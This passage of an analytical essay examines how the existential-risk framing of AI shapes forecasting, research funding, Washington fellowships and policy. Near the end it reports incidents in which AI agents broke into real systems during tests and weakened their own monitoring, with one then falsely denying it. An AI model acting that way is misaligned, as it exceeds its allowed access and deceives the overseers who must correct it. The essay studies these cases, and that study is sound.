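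FRI found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that their higher estimates of extinction deserve more trust. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI because they expected faster progress, but they made the larger errors on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where progress was slow. The tournament's most and least worried participants had also largely agreed about what AI would do in the near future. They disagreed about what would happen once it became very powerful, which benchmark scores don't settle.

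More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also assessed some of his own predictions and judged them too slow.

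The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has made some of the most specific predictions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

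The group's expected dates have moved back and forth. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they said that their earlier method, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what length of task would amount to full automation, or whether any length would.

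In November the forecast dates moved much closer. The model-testing non-profit METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

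Lifland and colleagues say their model was wrong, and they could tell by how much because they had published its probabilities beforehand. But their new dates depend more on METR's estimate than on any other source, so that estimate and the new forecast rest mostly on the same evidence.

### Whether rough numbers are better than words

Critics of this practice can fairly say that arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. Carlsmith's 40 per cent is a guess, and multiplying it by five other guesses does not make it more reliable. The problem gets worse when other people reuse a number. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, because they come from many people with good records, relevant expertise and reasons to be accurate. The forecasts may well be the best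 estimates available, but that does not make them good enough to support a precise conclusion, especially as the forecasters earned their good records on short-term questions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) handles borrowed numbers more carefully. It uses the AI Futures Project's figures for the chance of catastrophe: 75 per cent if companies develop AI at full speed, and about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper calls these figures illustrative judgments, not estimates of the real risk. A policy adviser who quotes only the conclusion could easily omit that warning.

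Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers are still guessing, only less clearly. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked the reviewers of Carlsmith's report for rough probabilities because words such as "plausible" are even less informative. Two reviewers could both call a catastrophe plausible when one means 2 per cent and the other 40. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director argues that policy debates need shared figures so that people can say how far their own estimates differ from those figures and why.

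Numerical forecasts also make it easier to challenge powerful organisations. When Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined what the company meant and put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6 per cent. Anyone will soon be able to check both forecasts against what happens.

This defence is convincing for forecasts that are clearly defined and can be checked soon. A P(doom) estimate can show how far apart two people are, and a breakdown like Carlsmith's can show where they disagree, but no result will arrive in time to correct either of them. A range such as Carlsmith's 1 to 40 per cent is more honest than "about 5 per cent", but much less useful to someone who has to choose a policy.

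Forecasts can also change what they predict. Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted* asks why *AI 2027* made its scenario feel inevitable when its authors hoped it would not happen, and why it didn't draw more attention to what people could do to prevent it. Lifland and colleagues have since been more direct, using their November forecast to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies take that advice, AI may not replace the best researchers in 2027, and the delay won't show whether the forecast was right.

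## How the framing of existential risk affects research and policy

The call for a pause is the most dramatic policy idea to come from people who fear extinction, but Ahmed and her co-authors are also interested in slower effects. Their account implies a chain of four steps:

1. People who accept longtermist ideas come to see existential risk as the most important problem in AI.
2. Donors who agree with them pay for work on it.
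3. Students and researchers choose topics that fit the available money, jobs and reading.
4. Members take posts in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the framing with them.

Jaźwińska and co-authors have the strongest evidence for the first two steps, because they studied the community's ideas and the grants of the FTX Future Fund. For the third, they describe how forums and career advice guide recruits, but this can't show how many would have chosen other work without that guidance. The fourth step is partly documented, since members do hold such posts, but the claim that their presence changed decisions is an inference. All four sites in the study belong to the community, and the authors address the community's influence outside it only in their discussion.

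Jaźwińska and her co-authors observe that extinction became a regular subject in the news within about a year, and that policymakers in America and Europe then turned to the AI safety community for solutions. The timing fits their argument, but the public also first used ChatGPT in those months. They review objections to the community under the heading "Public critique", including the view that it is at odds with the AI ethics community, and find that its influence persisted anyway. Money and well-placed members could explain that, but officials could also have heard both sides and found the warnings more convincing.

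### How money reaches the research agenda

Roytburg and Miller trace the field's concern with existential risk to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They say that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned that concern into a technical agenda of five problems. A cleaning robot can illustrate two of them. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases (a negative side effect), or cover a mess so that its sensors no longer detect it (reward hacking). The other three are supervising systems whose work is hard to check, letting them explore safely, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. A researcher can work on any of these without believing that AI might kill everyone, so readers can infer little about an author's beliefs from a paper's topic.

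Funders state the existential framing of risk more explicitly. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* asks researchers to prepare for systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people". Someone who studies whether hiring software discriminates against women would struggle to present that work as a response to this call.

Ahmed's example of professors who used FTX money to buy themselves out of teaching shows that a grant can reach people who don't share the donor's ideas. But she did not say what they would otherwise have studied, and the third step depends on that. Comparing applicants who narrowly won such grants with those who narrowly missed them, before and after the decision, would show whether the money changed their topics or only gave them more time.

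Other pressures steer research in the same direction as the donors do, and none of them requires a belief in existential risk. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which gathers experts' views on research with human participants, notes that such research costs more than testing a model and that grants rarely allow for the extra cost. Fellowships train junior researchers well but pass on the field's narrow range of methods. Until very recently, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated on what their models can do and paid less attention to how people use them. Because company papers tend to attract more citations, they influence which gaps other researchers think are worth filling.

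Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Critics who complain of its dominance may still be right, because one donor can dominate a field that is tiny compared with the industry it studies.

### What safety researchers work on

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a wide range of motives for safety research and a great deal of practical work on current systems, such as making them robust against deliberately misleading inputs. They argue that these results challenge the common association of AI safety with existential risk, and would rather treat it as part of the safety of technology in general. They think the existential framing may put off researchers who come to safety from other directions,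 mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures.

A second review seems to contradict theirs. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold, often unsubstantiated claims, speculative calculations and definitions of AI that relied on consciousness or self-awareness. Few of the papers discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

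Most of the difference comes from the search terms. Bareis and his colleagues looked for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and kept only papers that were primarily about the subject. An experimental paper on deceptive models would not appear in their sample if it never mentioned extinction. The two reviews suggest that writing about extinction and doing technical safety research are often separate activities, which counts against the idea that the framing determines the research. However, neither review gives much weight to forum posts, where the five authors found that the community does much of its thinking.

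The framing probably affects which work counts as "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the field often treats research on some AI harms as marginal, or as something other than safety. When a funder or government institute offers money for "AI safety", the label influences who applies.

### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

The best-documented case of members moving into government is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon. At the time, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. An Open Philanthropy web page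 said that fellows would help draft legislation.

In the interview with Hendrix, Jacob Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. The available figures point to a much smaller sum:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant for the 2022 fellows | $2.9 million |
| Everything Horizon spent in 2023 | $4.2 million |
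| Everything Horizon spent in 2024 | $5.2 million |

Open Philanthropy lists 15 fellows for 2022, only two of whom went to Congress. Horizon's later spending totals come from the tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and also cover staff, training and placements outside Congress. Horizon now offers a full fellow $113,000 a year plus up to $21,000 in other support, so $10 million would pay for about 75 fellows for a year. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports 15 placements in congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. Metcalf may have included other organisations, but Horizon's spending alone is far below Metcalf's figure.

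Where the fellows work matters more than the sum, because Congress has few staff who understand AI, and one well-informed person in the right office can affect a bill. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, told Bordelon that it does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Some fellows have since published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows, which is reasonable even if every fellow is independent.

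Think tanks received far more money. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) between 2019 and 2021. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House and hired a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, who helped design the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reconstructs this from government records, but adds that donors often support people who already agree with them. Chip controls are also weak evidence that concern about existential risk shaped policy, because many national security hawks want them for purely military reasons.

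In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy, circulated a plan to license advanced AI and told recipients that about 40 congressional staffers had seen it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licences would entrench the leading companies. She and other critics noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial ties to Open Philanthropy or to its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies most. The critics expected the companies to want licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

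The framing appears in the text of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the bill with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Under the blueprint, a system is safe if independent auditors have checked it and it does not discriminate. SB 1047 was mainly about preventing mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could therefore satisfy one document and fail the other. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on extinction, helped draft SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

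The veto supports a more modest view of the community's power. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites Ahmed and her co-authors on how widely the community's members have spread, but judges that the community's early efforts "fell flat". An open letter calling for a pause attracted headlines but did not slow the companies. Even so, the community's ideas helped shape what legislators debated. Hendrix recalled that at one of the Senate's AI forums, Schumer asked each participant for their P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Participants who wanted to discuss other harms, such as biased hiring software, would have had to answer that question first.

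### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Ahmed thinks questions like Schumer's have a downside. Speaking for herself in the interview, she said the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety was leading policymakers towards rules that might change nothing, while they put off problems whose solutions they could test. She gave the example of bioweapons, which are still hard to build even though instructions have been on the internet for decades. This objection is weaker than it was. The risk depends on whether AI makes the hard parts easier, and according to Open Philanthropy's 2025 appeal, leading systems outperform human experts at virology tasks relevant to creating new pathogens. Laboratory work remains an obstacle, but a system that can correct a novice's mistakes is more useful than a page of instructions.

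Her broader claim is known as the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets it out formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as technology executives dominating policy discussions while promoting self-regulation, and politicians concentrating on possible future systems. The second is that a discussion with those effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The paper accepts that executives are prominent, though not the only voices, but questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent, since the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could probably get a meeting with a senator anyway.

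In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such narratives make people less concerned about immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

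This is good evidence that the public can worry about both dangers at once. It is much weaker evidence about governments and donors, which have to divide limited resources. A survey respondent can rate both dangers as serious, but a committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that people in Washington feel they get "one shot" at a technology before Congress loses interest. A RAND spokesman said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside others. Both may be right, since Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators and the spokesman about researchers.

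Government responses have been mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with civil rights, lost jobs and biosecurity together, so its use of "safety" included present harms. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris suggested that explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner are "existential" for the woman they threaten. The Senate working group's 2024 roadmap included a section on risks but made headlines for its emphasis on innovation. Enthusiasm for innovation may have drawn more attention away from the safety and ethics communities than they drew from each other.

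Roytburg and Miller counted nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, which doesn't suggest that one subject has displaced the other in research either. But both subjects could have grown while one received most of the new money. Coding hearings, bills and grants by subject would test directly whether attention to discrimination, surveillance and similar harms fell below its earlier trend once extinction became a popular topic in 2023.

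### Whether the danger is still speculative

Many of these objections assume that the danger is speculative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) puts this most strongly, saying that "none of the prerequisite phenomena have materialised" for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Two of these phenomena are recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and strategic misalignment. The paper concludes that their absence after 60 years should make people more sceptical. That reasoning was fair, but within a year AI had begun to speed up AI research at leading companies, and companies had reported misaligned behaviour outside the laboratory.

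In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. One of OpenAI's cases looks more like deceit. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents twice took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring systems, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

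These incidents allow researchers to investigate loss of control as well as argue about it. None of them shows that an AI system wants power or could keep it, and a reckless agent is still far from one that could cause human extinction. The companies also had the best access to the evidence and chose how to describe it. Outside checks are rare in published research too. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and had only one coder, but even the upper end of the margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check below 28 per cent.

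In October 2026, the outside evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the risk will not stay low as models become more capable unless safeguards improve too. This is a stronger case for urgency than any P(doom) estimate, because it is based on examining particular systems and Anthropic can answer it with better evidence.

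The framing has also spread well beyond the donors and forums that the five authors studied. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Open Philanthropy's grants and Horizon's fellows can hardly explain the essay. It is not independent confirmation of the risk, because Chinese officials can read the same papers and incident reports as everyone else, but it makes it harder to treat the fear of extinction as a concern of only one Western movement.

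Taking the danger more seriously does not settle what to do about it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative and may automate AI research. They expect the pace of its effects to depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. Much of that work could proceed without the safety and ethics communities agreeing about extinction. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its software fails is better protected against a rogue agent, a criminal gang and an ordinary bug.
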